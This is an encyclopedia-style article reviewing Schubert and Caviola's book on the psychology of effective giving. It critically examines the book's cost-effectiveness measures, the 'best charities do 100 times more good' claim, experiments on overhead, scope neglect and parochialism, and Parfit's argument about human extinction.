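# Schubert and Caviola's Effective Altruism and the Human Mind

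## The book, its idea of effectiveness and its reception

*Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, by Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola, is a book on the psychology of helping. Oxford University Press published it in May 2024 as an open-access title, free to read. Schubert and Caviola ask why people who give money and time to others so often choose ways of helping that do little good, and what might change that. Their standard is effective altruism, the idea of using what one gives to others so that it does the most good. The movement of the same name took shape around 2010.

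### Authors, thesis and standpoint

Schubert is a researcher in philosophy and psychology who has spent much of his career working within the effective altruism movement. He had just left the Centre for Effective Altruism for a moral psychology laboratory at Oxford when the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published its interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules*. He later worked at the London School of Economics and then for Effective Altruism Sweden. Caviola wrote his doctorate under Nadira Faber, who led the Oxford laboratory, and then worked with the psychologist Joshua Greene at Harvard.

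Schubert and Caviola ran many of their experiments together, and Schubert describes the book in his researcher profile as a compilation of that research. For example, *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) reports that lay donors given a series of giving tasks held false beliefs about which gifts do the most good and also lacked the motivation to choose those gifts. Effective Ventures Foundation and Open Philanthropy, both funders close to the movement, paid for the research, though that doesn't make the experiments wrong.

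Americans give about $500 billion a year to charity, some 2% of the country's output, and 23% of them volunteer. Neither a thoroughly cynical nor a thoroughly idealistic account of human nature can explain why people give so much but send so little of it to the charities that would do the most good with it. Schubert and Caviola argue that people choose by feeling. They say many donors hold wrong beliefs about what works, and many have other preferences that they put ahead of doing the most good. The norms around giving allow this. In Schubert and Caviola's view, hardly anyone punishes donors for giving effectively, but donors earn little credit for it and no blame for doing otherwise, so they follow their feelings.

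Five chapters describe the obstacles: norms of giving, insensitivity to scale, neglect of distant beneficiaries, reluctance to prioritise, and misconceptions about what effectiveness is. The next four cover remedies, starting with modest techniques such as information and incentives, then finding people who already lean towards effective altruism, and then changing society's values. They end with advice for readers who want to live by these ideas without burning out.

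Persuading someone to double their donations is hard and would only double the good they do. If the best charities do 100 times more good than average ones, persuading the same person to switch from an average charity to one of the best would achieve far more. This reasoning underlies the whole project, and Schubert and Caviola conclude from it that psychologists, who have mostly studied how much people give, should focus much more on where they give.

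Schubert and Caviola write openly as advocates of effective altruism. They compare how people behave with how they should behave by its ideal, and suggest that readers who reject the ideal can still learn from the description. That seems right, but the word "obstacle" mixes the description with the ideal. A donor who thinks that low office costs make a charity save more lives is wrong about a fact and would presumably like to know it. A donor who supports cancer research because her mother died of cancer, knowing the money would do more good elsewhere, has made no factual mistake. Only someone who already believes that help should go where it does the most good can call her preference an obstacle.

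Donors' own reports narrow this gap a little. In a 2010 survey of American donors that Schubert and Caviola cite, 90% named effectiveness among their key criteria for choosing a charity, and 72% thought the charities they supported were effective. Many donors therefore seem to fall short of a standard they profess, though some may have taken effectiveness to mean a well-run office rather than lives saved per dollar.

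### Measuring effectiveness

Schubert and Caviola define effectiveness as the number of lives saved, or the amount of other good done, with a given amount of resources. Counting only lives saved has two faults. It treats adding one year to someone's life the same as adding fifty, and it leaves out the benefit of curing a painful disease that isn't fatal.

Health economists deal with both by using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: a year of life weighted by the health in which a person lives it. The weights usually come from patients. If people with a disease say they would trade two years with it for one year in full health, a year with the disease is worth 0.5 QALYs. The book's example compares two treatments that each cost $10,000:

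- Curing a painful disease raises 40 years of life from 0.5 to full health. The gain is 40 × 0.5 = 20 QALYs, or 2 per $1,000.
- Saving a patient who then lives 10 more years in full health gains 10 × 1 = 10 QALYs, or 1 per $1,000.

So the treatment that saves no life is twice as effective by this measure. But the result depends heavily on the weight. If patients had rated a year with the disease at 0.8, the cure would gain only 40 × 0.2 = 8 QALYs, and the life-saving treatment would be more effective. The ranking reverses at a weight of 0.75.

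QALYs measure only health, so comparing a cancer charity with a school requires a broader measure. Schubert and Caviola use the well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which weights a year of life by overall well-being. Well-being can be defined as happiness, the fulfillment of desires, or the possession of certain goods, such as knowledge and freedom. They define it as happiness for convenience, since researchers can survey people about how happy they are and try to trace what an intervention changed. They argue that the choice of definition matters less than it seems, because philosophers who value other things usually give happiness considerable weight too.

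Schubert and Caviola acknowledge that the estimates are rough. One person's happiness is hard to compare with another's. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a particular gift. If another donor would have filled the charity's funding gap, the gift changes less than the donor thinks. Indirect effects are difficult to measure too. For example, some researchers argue that treating children for parasitic worms also improves their education by letting them return to school.

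Nobody knows in advance what a gift will achieve, so the last part of the measure is expected value. This is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of saving no one, a 30% chance of saving one life and a 30% chance of saving two. Its expected value is (0.4 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) = 0.9 lives. Schubert and Caviola say donors should choose the option with the highest expected value.

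### Objections to the measure

Adding up WELLBYs treats a gain to a happy person as equal to the same gain to a miserable one, and egalitarian philosophers object that the worst off should count for more. Schubert and Caviola reply that the two approaches mostly lead to the same gifts in practice, because an extra dollar does more for the happiness of a poor person than of a rich one. They grant that this holds in many cases but not all, and their reply does not resolve the disagreement where helping the worst off is expensive.

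Other critics doubt that one can compare a museum with a malaria programme at all. Schubert and Caviola reply with an analogy. If you were lost in the woods and came to a fork, with only a slight reason to think the left path led home, you would be foolish to ignore that reason and toss a coin. Donors also have to choose, so they should use whatever evidence they have. This reply works well against people who find the evidence thin, but less well against a philosopher who holds that art and health are valuable in ways that can't be measured on a common scale, because the walker has a single, known destination.

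Schubert and Caviola add that precision is unnecessary when differences in effectiveness are large. Nobody needs an exact figure to see that bed nets against malaria are more effective than sports facilities at American universities. That is true, but they concede that the comparison may look contrived, and the argument helps only where the differences are in fact large.

Investors have good reason to avoid risk, because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. The hundredth life saved, however, matters as much as the first, so Schubert and Caviola think donors should be neutral about risk. In an experiment they report, Charity A would certainly save one life with $1,000, while Charity B had a 10% chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saved none, which makes 10 lives in expectation. Participants tended to choose A. Others, who had read an explanation of why B was more effective,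 were on average torn between the two.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends some aversion to risk in such choices. Schubert and Caviola acknowledge the debate but argue that B's advantage is so large that even a moderately risk-averse donor would choose it. On Buchak's theory, a rational person may give the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. Someone who squares the probability treats a 10% chance as if it were 1%, so B is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 life, the same as A. Anyone less cautious than that should pick B, and anyone more cautious should pick A. The argument therefore holds for mildly risk-averse donors, but whether it holds for moderately risk-averse ones depends on what counts as moderate.

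### The claim that the best charities do 100 times more good

Much of the book's urgency comes from the claim in its introduction that the best charities can do "at least 100 times" as much good as an average one. Schubert and Caviola cite surveys of experts for this. The number goes back to a 2020 paper, *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, in which Caviola, Schubert and colleagues asked several groups to compare the lives saved per dollar by the best charity helping the world's poorest people and by an average one.

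Among 168 Americans recruited online, the median answer was 1.5, 1.6 or 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Among 200 people at Oxford, mostly young, it was 2 times, and among 861 effective altruists it was 50 times. Among 45 experts in fields such as health economics, international development and charity evaluation, it was 100 times. Another 33 people began the expert survey but either did not finish or said they were not experts.

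The book's "average expert estimate" is the median, which is clearly a better summary than the mean of 10,857. One of the 45 experts answered 450,000, which alone added 10,000 to the mean. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged widely, from 14 to 200, but even 14 is far above what most laypeople guessed.

Still, the survey collected opinions and did not measure any charity's effectiveness. The researchers found some of their experts by asking other experts for names, and they warned respondents that the question, which they had written for laypeople, might be underspecified. They took the median answer as the best available estimate of the truth, which it may be. The wording in the introduction is a bit stronger than the data. "At least" is an odd way to describe a median, since about half the experts gave 100 or less, and the question concerned only global poverty charities. Schubert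 and Caviola suspect that the gaps between different causes are larger still, but the survey did not test that.

Laypeople also greatly underestimated how much it costs to save a life. The median American in the sample believed that the best charity could do it for $100 and an average one for $150. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated the cost at roughly $2,000 for the best charities. If the experts' ratio is right, an average charity would need about $200,000. People seem to underestimate the gap between charities largely because they think ordinary ones can save lives very cheaply.

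#### Does learning the number change giving?

Caviola and colleagues then told some participants that the best charities are 100 times more effective than average, told others 1.5 times, and gave a third group no figure. All 423 had an imaginary $100 to allocate between a top charity and an average one, and could either give it all to the top charity or split it into $60 and $40. The share who gave everything to the top charity was 37% without a figure, 38% at 1.5 times and 56% at 100 times. In the book, Schubert and Caviola report the rise from 37% to 56% but don't mention that participants had only those two options.

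*Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* describes further studies, not included in the main article, that used real charities and real money. The table compares giving by people told that charities' effectiveness differs by a factor of 1.5 with giving by people told that it differs by a factor of 100.

| Task | Told 1.5 times | Told 100 times |
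|---|---|---|
| Give all $100 to the top charity, or split $60/$40 (share giving all) | 38% | 56% |
| Divide $100 freely (average to the top charity) | $65 | $70 |
| Divide $100 freely, second study | $49 | $51 |
| The same, after also hearing that most people guess 1.5 times | $43 | $64 |
| Pay $50 of $100 to learn which of five charities is the best (share paying) | 15% | 60% |

When people could divide the money as they liked, the larger number on its own made no significant difference. In the first of those studies, the group that heard "100 times" gave more than a group that heard nothing about effectiveness ($70 against $57), but so did the group that heard "10 times". People also believed the figure they heard, and repeated it when asked. It affected their giving only when the task gave them something to compare it with, such as other people's guesses or the price of finding out. So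 a wrong belief about the gap is one cause of ineffective giving, as the team conclude, but correcting it does less than the 56% suggests.

#### Evidence from health programmes

Schubert and Caviola also use cost-effectiveness estimates of health programmes to show the gap in effectiveness between charities, but their best-known illustration contains an error. They compare training guide dogs with treating trachoma, an eyelid infection that can cause blindness. However, the $1,000 cost they quote is for cataract surgery, which treats a different condition, and they then draw their conclusion about trachoma charities. A guide dog costs up to $50,000, which makes the difference fiftyfold. In their 2020 article, Caviola and colleagues had used an estimate of under $50 for trachoma surgery, which made it a thousandfold. Either ratio supports the general point that method matters more than thrift,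 but the ratio changes by a factor of 20 depending on which operation is used. Guide dogs also don't restore sight, so the comparison is not quite between two prices for the same benefit.

The larger ratios come from *Disease Control Priorities*, a 2006 overview of health programmes in poor countries, as cited by the philosopher Toby Ord. Educating high-risk groups about AIDS was estimated to be 1,400 times more cost-effective than surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. The best programmes, including bed nets, were 15,000 times more cost-effective than the worst. Most programmes on the list are modestly cost-effective and a very few are enormously more so, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

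These figures compare the best with the worst, whereas the 100-times claim compares the best with the average. They also describe treatments, not charities, and a charity could in principle replace a poor treatment with a good one. Schubert and Caviola acknowledge this and suggest why charities don't. A shop that charged 100 times the going price would soon close, but donors rarely reward effectiveness, so an ineffective charity can survive as long as people like it. This is plausible and would also explain why laypeople guess so low, since they would be reasoning from their experience of shops.

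Measurement error is a more awkward problem. The programme at the top of a long list of rough estimates is probably there partly by luck. If every programme did the same good per dollar, but the estimates were off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the list could still show a hundredfold gap between top and bottom. Health programmes are not all equally effective, so some of the spread in the 2006 data is surely real, but how much depends on how noisy the estimates were. A careful reader would adjust the extreme estimates towards the middle, whereas Schubert and Caviola quote the 2006 ratios unadjusted. Measurement error also weakens their reassurance that small errors won't upset a ranking when the differences are large, because those differences may themselves come from large errors.

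The argument probably does not need the ratio to be as high as a hundred. Three quarters of the experts put it at about 14 or higher, and at that ratio a donor who switched to a more effective charity would still do far more good than one who doubled her gift. Choosing well would therefore still matter more than giving more, but the confidence with which the book presents the figure of a hundred is harder to defend.

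### Reception

Scholarly reviews of the book are hard to find, and most of the public response comes from people in or near the movement. The fullest response is a summary by Alex Savard, who used a language model to help condense the book's 65,000 words into 5,000 and posted the result on the movement's main online forum (Savard (2024), *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind: a 5000 Word Summary*). Savard calls it the first book-length treatment of its subject and "a great book", and expects practitioners to cite it often, but says the post "isn't a review". Commenters were friendly too. One, who teaches a course on the psychology of effective altruism, considered making the book required reading. Another had hoped to hand out copies at a university club fair but gave up the idea after seeing the $89 price, and someone suggested printing the free PDF instead. Savard's post also links to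 a free audiobook that Aaron Bergman had already released.

Schubert has also discussed the book on podcasts, including The Human Podcast's *The Psychology of 'Effective Altruism'* (2024) and an episode of London Futurists. The London Futurists hosts attribute to Schubert the view that most giving is ineffective, without commenting on it. Their list of further reading includes a *Time* article reporting that the movement's leaders were warned about Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, years before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

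## Why donors pass over the most effective charities

Telling donors how much charities differ in effectiveness changes their giving only modestly, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A donor may pass over the best charity because she has a false belief about what her money would do, because she knows the facts but wants something else more, or because she follows a norm that lets donors choose as they like. Explaining the facts should change her choice if a false belief is the cause, but not if she simply prefers the less effective option. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow based their 2020 experiments on this reasoning. To study norms, researchers ask people what somebody else ought to do.

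### Giving by feeling

Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, asked 126 people how they should make six kinds of decision and scored their answers from 1 (go by objective measures) to 7 (go by personal preference). Art scored 5.68, charities 4.85, restaurants 4.74, mobile phones 3.88, investments 3.74 and medical treatments 3.42. One of the three questions was whether the choice should reflect "my personal tastes or values", and a donor whose chief value is saving lives could agree with that. But answers to the other two questions, about objective measures, showed the same gap between charities and investments.

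People also pass over the most effective option when they are told which one it is. Schubert and Caviola describe another study by the same team, in which participants learned that independent evaluators rated arthritis research the most effective, heart disease research second and cancer research last. Most would have given to cancer research, and only a small minority to arthritis research. Unless they distrusted the evaluators, the participants who chose cancer research were not mistaken about its effectiveness.

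Many people think donors should give to the causes they feel attached to. Berman and colleagues told 404 participants about Mary, who could spend $100 on feeding five African children for a month or on two hours of job training for a homeless person in her community. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the local charity) to 7 (definitely the African one). When Mary felt attached to local causes, their advice to her averaged 3.00, while their answers about which charity did more good averaged 4.55. The second average is only a little above the midpoint, so many participants weren't convinced that the African charity did more good. It was 5.59 when Mary felt attached to distant causes, so some participants seem to have let her feelings affect that judgement too.

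The clearest evidence of a norm is that participants' answers depended on who was deciding. Most said a donor should support cancer research but the president of a local medical research centre should support arthritis research, even though the diseases and ratings were the same in both cases. Schubert and Caviola infer that many donors would put their feelings aside if the norm required it. They may be right, but a president spends other people's money, and participants may have thought donors are entitled to spend their own as they like.

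Caviola and Schubert tested when people think they have a duty to be effective. One group imagined receiving leaflets from two malaria charities, one of them ten times more effective than the other. Most said it wouldn't be wrong to give to neither, or to give to the less effective one. Another group imagined that they could save either ten children or one from drowning in a pond, at no risk to themselves. On average, this group thought they had to act, and they were more inclined than the first group to say they had to choose the more effective option.

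Schubert and Caviola attribute the difference to how responsible people feel. The best predictor of people's sense of obligation was whether others could also help. The person at the pond is alone, while a donor knows that other people could give and may think effectiveness is the charity's job. Unlike the person at the pond, the donor also has to spend money and take the tenfold difference on trust.

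The philosopher Theron Pummer thinks most people are wrong about the leaflets. He argues that giving may be optional because it is a real sacrifice, but that once someone has decided to give, choosing the better charity requires little extra sacrifice and does others far more good. Most participants do say it is wrong to choose the worse option when the better one would save the same people and others as well. They object much less when the better option would save a different group instead.

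Donors who calculate may also face social penalties, though these seem mild. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) described a grandmother who won $2,000 and either donated it for mosquito nets or paid for her grandson's car repairs. In a second story, an engineer spent her weekend either rebuilding strangers' flooded houses or keeping her lonely mother company. The 192 participants rated the women who helped strangers as less loyal than those who helped family (4.64 against 6.55 out of 7), less warm (5.28 against 6.27) and worse friends, but as equally moral and better political leaders. Both women had to choose between family and strangers, so the result may not apply to someone who moves her donation from a cancer charity to a malaria charity. Another study, which Schubert and Caviola cite, is closer to that case. It found that people saw donors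 who give from the heart as warmer and more trustworthy than donors who use cost-effectiveness estimates.

Giving by feeling, then, looks like a preference that a norm permits, and false beliefs play a small part in it.

### Scope neglect

Even people who want to save as many lives as possible may offer no more money to save many lives than to save a few. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In a 1992 study by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, two groups said how much they would pay to clean up polluted lakes in a particular region of Ontario, and a third group said how much they would pay to clean up all the polluted lakes in the province. The amounts differed little.

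Each group saw only one option, which psychologists call separate evaluation. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed why this matters using two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in good condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 20,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both side by side, in joint evaluation, offered more for the bigger one. A donor who reads a single appeal likewise has nothing to compare it with.

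Schubert and Caviola argue that people don't endorse scope neglect when they think about it. When Stephan Dickert and colleagues asked participants whether aid should rise in proportion to the number of victims or more slowly, a large majority said in proportion. Scope neglect is therefore closer to a mistake than to a preference, since people fail to apply a principle they accept.

The book's real-world example is less convincing. In 2010 donors gave $3.1 billion after an earthquake in Haiti that affected three million people, and $2.1 billion after floods in Pakistan that affected 20 million. That is roughly $1,030 per affected person in Haiti and $105 in Pakistan. But the earthquake killed far more people, so donors may have been responding to deaths. An effective donor also needs to know how much good another dollar would do, which can't be inferred from the size of a disaster alone.

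Comparing options doesn't always help, either. The people who preferred cancer research saw all three options. Berman and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly compared options within a single cause, such as saving one child or eight from the same disease. When the causes differ, people can see the numbers and still choose the cause they care about. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*, Berman also warns that a focus on effectiveness may weaken people's emotional connection with a cause and reduce donations overall.

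The evidence is weaker for the related identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one person with a name and a face than to many anonymous people. When a girl known as Baby Jessica fell into a Texas well in 1987, donors sent more than $700,000. Schubert and Caviola concede that several attempts to replicate the effect have failed, including repeats of well-known experiments from 2005 and 2007. Three chapters later, they still cite it without this warning, as a parallel to donors' dislike of overhead. Scope neglect doesn't depend on the effect, because people can be insensitive to large numbers without caring less about a crowd than about one person.

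### Reluctance to leave anyone out

Supporting only the best charity means giving nothing to the others, and many donors dislike that. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow asked participants whether they would split an imaginary $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one or give it all to the effective one. On a scale from 1 (definitely split) to 7 (definitely give it all), the average answer was 3.22, compared with 4.83 among people who had read that giving everything to the effective charity does more good. Participants who hadn't read this thought, on average, that splitting was about equally effective. This false belief explains part of the splitting, but many people still chose to split after reading the correction.

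Schubert and Caviola argue that donors should give each additional dollar where it would do the most good. A small gift should therefore go entirely to the most effective charity, because it barely changes what that charity can do with more money. Splitting the gift is tempting because it sounds reasonable to give in proportion to effectiveness, with two thirds of the money going to a charity that is twice as effective as the other. Suppose one charity saves a life for $5,000 and another for $10,000. Giving $100 to the first saves 0.02 lives in expectation, while splitting it two to one saves about 0.017, a loss of one sixth.

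Large donors are an exception. Someone who can pay for a charity's entire medicine programme may find that the charity has no equally good use for further money. She should then give to the second-best charity, and perhaps the third. Some people object that the best charities would have more money than they could use if everyone gave only to them. Schubert and Caviola answer that most donors won't, and that those who do can watch what others give and switch once a charity has enough.

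Schubert and Caviola also reject the comparison with investors, who spread their money to reduce risk, because they think donors should be neutral about risk. A risk-averse donor who isn't sure which charity is best may still have a reason to split their donations, despite the marginal-dollar argument.

Other donors split their donations because they think it is fair. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. One would reach half the population and save 1,100 lives, and the other would reach everyone and save 1,000. Most laypeople, and many experts in medical decision-making, preferred the second because it seemed fairer.

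Schubert and Caviola think this applies fairness to groups when it should apply to individuals. A malaria patient who is still waiting for treatment gains nothing from other malaria patients' treatment, so it would be no fairer to help a cancer patient next. They add that people tend to want hospitals to favour the cheaper cures when they don't know which illness they will have, since that improves their own chances. In the screening example, someone who didn't know which half she belonged to would be 10% more likely to be saved under the first test.

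This is a strong reply if a lottery decides who gets the test. But if the test goes only to people who live near a large hospital, everyone else knows in advance that they have no chance. They can object to that without valuing groups above individuals. Donors who split on these grounds are acting on a considered preference, and explaining the arithmetic won't change it.

### Overhead and risk

Many donors judge a charity by its overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes to administration and similar costs. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, tested whether they do so because the ratio is easy to judge. The study described two charities with $1,000 each. Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two. The researchers divided 94 Americans into three groups.

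| What participants saw | Average gift to A (five lives) | Average gift to B (two lives) |
|---|---|---|
| One charity | $156 | $254 |
| Both charities | $310 | $102 |

The explanation is the same as for the dictionaries. Anyone can see that 60% is a lot of overhead, but few people know whether saving five lives for $1,000 is a good result. The book says that participants divided $1,000 between charity and themselves, but according to the original paper, they named a hypothetical gift of between $100 and $500, so they couldn't choose to give nothing.

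A second experiment, with 201 people, shows that ease of judgement isn't the only cause. Three charities each saved five lives, with overhead of 5%, 30% and 90%. People who saw just one of these charities offered $284, $192 and $117 respectively. A fourth charity had 5% overhead and saved only two lives, yet people who saw it alone offered $316, which was not statistically different from the $284 offered for saving five.

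When shown beside the fourth charity, the first three received $358, $294 and $241 respectively. The more effective charity received more each time, although the difference wasn't statistically significant at 90% overhead. The decline from $358 to $241 suggests that people also dislike overhead for its own sake, but Caviola and colleagues couldn't rule out that people took it as a sign of waste or corruption.

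An explanation reduces the preference for low-overhead charities about as much as it reduces splitting. In two studies, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow offered people a choice between a low-overhead charity of medium effectiveness and a high-overhead charity of high effectiveness. On a scale where 7 meant definitely choosing the more effective charity, the averages were 2.03 and 3.20 without an explanation, and 4.80 and 4.48 with one. This again suggests that both a false belief and a preference are involved.

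The same combination may explain why people preferred saving one life for certain to a 10% chance of saving 100, and why an explanation only left them torn. But the wording gave them another reason to be cautious. The safe charity's technique was "proven to work every time", whereas the risky one used "a more experimental technique", so some participants may have doubted that the chance was really 10%.

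Members of the effective altruism movement gave effectively on all the tasks that Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow set, so the tasks weren't too confusing to answer well. However, these participants had probably encountered the arguments before.

### A large replication

Many of these experiments were small, and small psychology experiments have often failed to replicate. The best check so far is Chan and Feldman's *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025). It repeated four studies that Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska published in 2011, using 1,403 American online participants instead of about 273. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Feldman had also co-written two of the failed replications of the identifiable victim effect, so he was unlikely to be biased toward confirming earlier findings.

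The table shows the main results. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the distance in standard deviations between the average answer and the answer of someone without the preference in question. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Choice between two charities | Average share of the gift | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Equally effective, but one spends less on advertising or overhead | 73–75% to that one | 0.70 |
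| Equally effective now, but one cost less in the past | 60–70% to that one | 0.59 |
| One saves more lives per dollar | 13–19% to the worse one | 0.63 |
| One project, or several slightly less effective ones | 31% to the several | 1.18 |
| One publishes donors' names, the other doesn't | 65% to the anonymous one | 0.54 |
| Another donor pays the overhead of one | 67% to that one | 0.60 |

Donors do have these preferences, but most of these choices don't reduce the good they do. In the first two rows, the charities do equal good with a new gift, so a donor who dislikes overhead can avoid it without doing less good. In one version of the third row, the better charity saved a life for $10,000 and the worse one for $12,500. Participants gave the worse one 19% of their money, which lost less than 4% of the lives they could have saved. In one of the four studies, about 32% of answers gave something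 to the worse charity when participants were asked what felt best or was right, and 28% still did when they were asked what would do the most good. Most of this splitting therefore seems to come from a mistaken belief or carelessness, and only a little from a preference.

Chan and Feldman themselves raise the problem of carelessness. The ideal answer in the third and fourth rows is to give nothing to the worse option, so every inattentive participant who clicks on 50/50 increases the apparent effect. The figure of 1.18 has another weakness. In one version, a single project had a 75% chance of helping 10,000 children, while five smaller projects each had a 70% chance of helping 2,000. The single project would help 7,500 children on average and the five together 7,000, but if the five succeed or fail independently, the chance of helping nobody drops from 25% to about 0.2%. Many people would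 consider it sensible to choose the five for that reason, and such a choice reflects caution about risk more than a taste for variety.

A fifth finding, that people prefer voluntary charity to taxes (*d* = 0.29), depends largely on one of the four questions used to measure it. That question asked which arrangement gave more freedom of choice, and a voluntary one does so by definition. Without it, the preference remained in only one of five scenarios, which concerned an epidemic.

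### Hypothetical gifts and real ones

Nearly all of these participants were giving away imaginary money. Caviola and colleagues cite research suggesting that hypothetical choices carry over to real ones, but a finding about anonymity gives reason to doubt this. Chan and Feldman expected people to prefer the charity that publishes donors' names, and found the opposite. Yet only 33% of donors in a sample from the fundraising site GoFundMe chose to stay anonymous. People can appear modest in a survey without giving anything up, and the same may be true of appearing rational or fair.

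*The puzzle and challenge*, a review of the barriers to effective giving, is more sceptical. It says the evidence for biases such as scope neglect comes largely from small experiments outside charitable giving, and that publication bias and selective analysis can make chance results in such experiments look solid. That criticism doesn't apply to Chan and Feldman's study, but they didn't test scope neglect, the arthritis choice or the drowning children.

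Their participants also saw two charities side by side, which real donors seldom do. In a 2015 survey that Schubert and Caviola cite, only 9% of American donors had researched several charities to compare them. Most real donors are therefore more like the participants in the 2014 experiments who saw a single charity, and those groups gave no more for five lives than for two.

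## Distant people, future generations and human extinction

Schubert and Caviola argue that people favour those who are close to them in space, time and species, although helping those who are far away often does more good. Helping distant beneficiaries does more good partly because few donors look for ways to do it, so many cheap ways still lack money.

Schubert and Caviola trace this favouritism to evolution, following the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Humans evolved in small bands that were often hostile to one another. People who helped other members of their band could expect help in return, which made them more likely to survive, so warm feelings towards fellow members spread. Helping an outsider, an animal or a remote descendant brought no such return.

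The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but the book's experiments don't test it. They show whom people favour today, which upbringing or custom could also explain. Caviola and other colleagues found, for example, that children aged six to nine are much less likely than adults to put humans before animals. Schubert and Caviola conclude that this preference is probably partly innate and partly cultural. Even if favouritism did evolve, that wouldn't make it wrong, since parents' love for their children evolved too.

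### Distant people and animals

Only about one in ten dollars that Americans give to charity goes abroad. Schubert and Caviola call the preference for one's own community or country "parochialism". In one of their experiments, Americans read about a charity for sick people in India and a similar one for sick people nearby. They thought the two were about equally cost-effective, although money usually does much more good in poorer countries. Most chose the local charity. Participants who had read that the Indian charity was more effective were more willing to support it, but many still chose the local one.

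People's preference for helping compatriots weakens when they imagine not knowing which of the affected people they are, a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked Americans to choose between an effective charity for Indians and a less effective one for Americans. Participants who imagined themselves behind the veil were more likely to choose the charity for Indians.

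Someone who believes in special obligations can accept this result without changing her mind. She thinks people owe more to their compatriots because of their relationship, just as parents owe more to their own children. The veil hides that relationship, so people behind it choose impartially. A mother who didn't know which child was hers would also choose impartially, but nobody would conclude that she owes her own child nothing extra.

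Schubert and Caviola acknowledge that not everyone agrees with helping distant people first. How much this disagreement matters depends on how much more good a donation does abroad. If a dollar does ten times as much good there, a donor would have to value a compatriot's welfare more than ten times as much as a foreigner's to prefer the local charity. Many people would accept that ratio for their own child, but perhaps not for a stranger in the next state.

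Speciesism, a term Singer popularised, is favouring members of one species over another because of their species. People kill more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, and many of these animals live in very poor conditions on factory farms. Yet animal and environmental organisations together receive 3% of American donations. In experiments by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, most participants chose to save humans over animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities, so beliefs about intelligence can't fully explain this preference.

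Reflection doesn't reliably make people more impartial between species. When Caviola and Valerio Capraro prompted participants to deliberate, the participants showed a weaker preference for dogs over pigs but a stronger preference for humans over animals.

### Present and future people

Schubert and Caviola use the word presentism for favouring people alive now over people who will live later. Their main evidence is a study by Amanda Geiser, Caviola and Joshua Lewis, who asked participants which of two charities they would give $100 to. One worked on present problems such as global poverty and health, and the other on preventing pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. The present-focused charity was chosen by 65.5% of participants and the future-focused charity by 34.5%. Another group first took the view of someone living 200 years from now and said how that person would want people today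 to donate. Of this group, 47.5% then chose the future-focused charity.

The book cites this study as an unpublished manuscript and gives no sample size. The choice of causes is also a problem, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill people alive today. A participant who cared only about the present might therefore still pick the "future" charity, and one who cared equally about people in 2200 might pick the poverty charity because its results seem more certain. The 13-point rise is hard to interpret because some participants may simply have repeated the answer they had just given on behalf of the future person.

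In climate change experiments from 2024, *Responsibility to future generations* compared five other ways of making people feel responsible for future people. All five strengthened intentions to protect the environment, but the effects were mostly small, and only a letter-writing exercise increased donations.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Concern for future people makes the most difference when their existence is at stake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

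- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. He expected most people to choose the former, because it involves far more deaths. He chose the latter, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time, whereas extinction would permanently rule out that future. This is what philosophers mean when they call extinction uniquely bad.

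The argument depends on how many people might live in the future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote what the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a conservative estimate: at least 10 million billion lives, more than a million for each person alive now. On Bostrom's figure, even someone who gives a future life only a thousandth of the weight of a present one should consider the loss of the future more than a thousand times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today.

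### The 2019 experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction about ordinary people. They first surveyed 183 Americans, 78% of whom said human extinction would be bad. On average, the group felt strongly that humanity should prevent it (6.01 out of 7).

For the main experiments, the researchers replaced Parfit's war with an unspecified catastrophe that "immediately kills" 80% or 100% of the world's population. They chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the scenario and asked them to rank the outcomes. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The table shows the share who chose the second difference and so found extinction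 uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wording | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | – |
| It makes people sterile but kills nobody | 47% | 29% | – |
| Added text on long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

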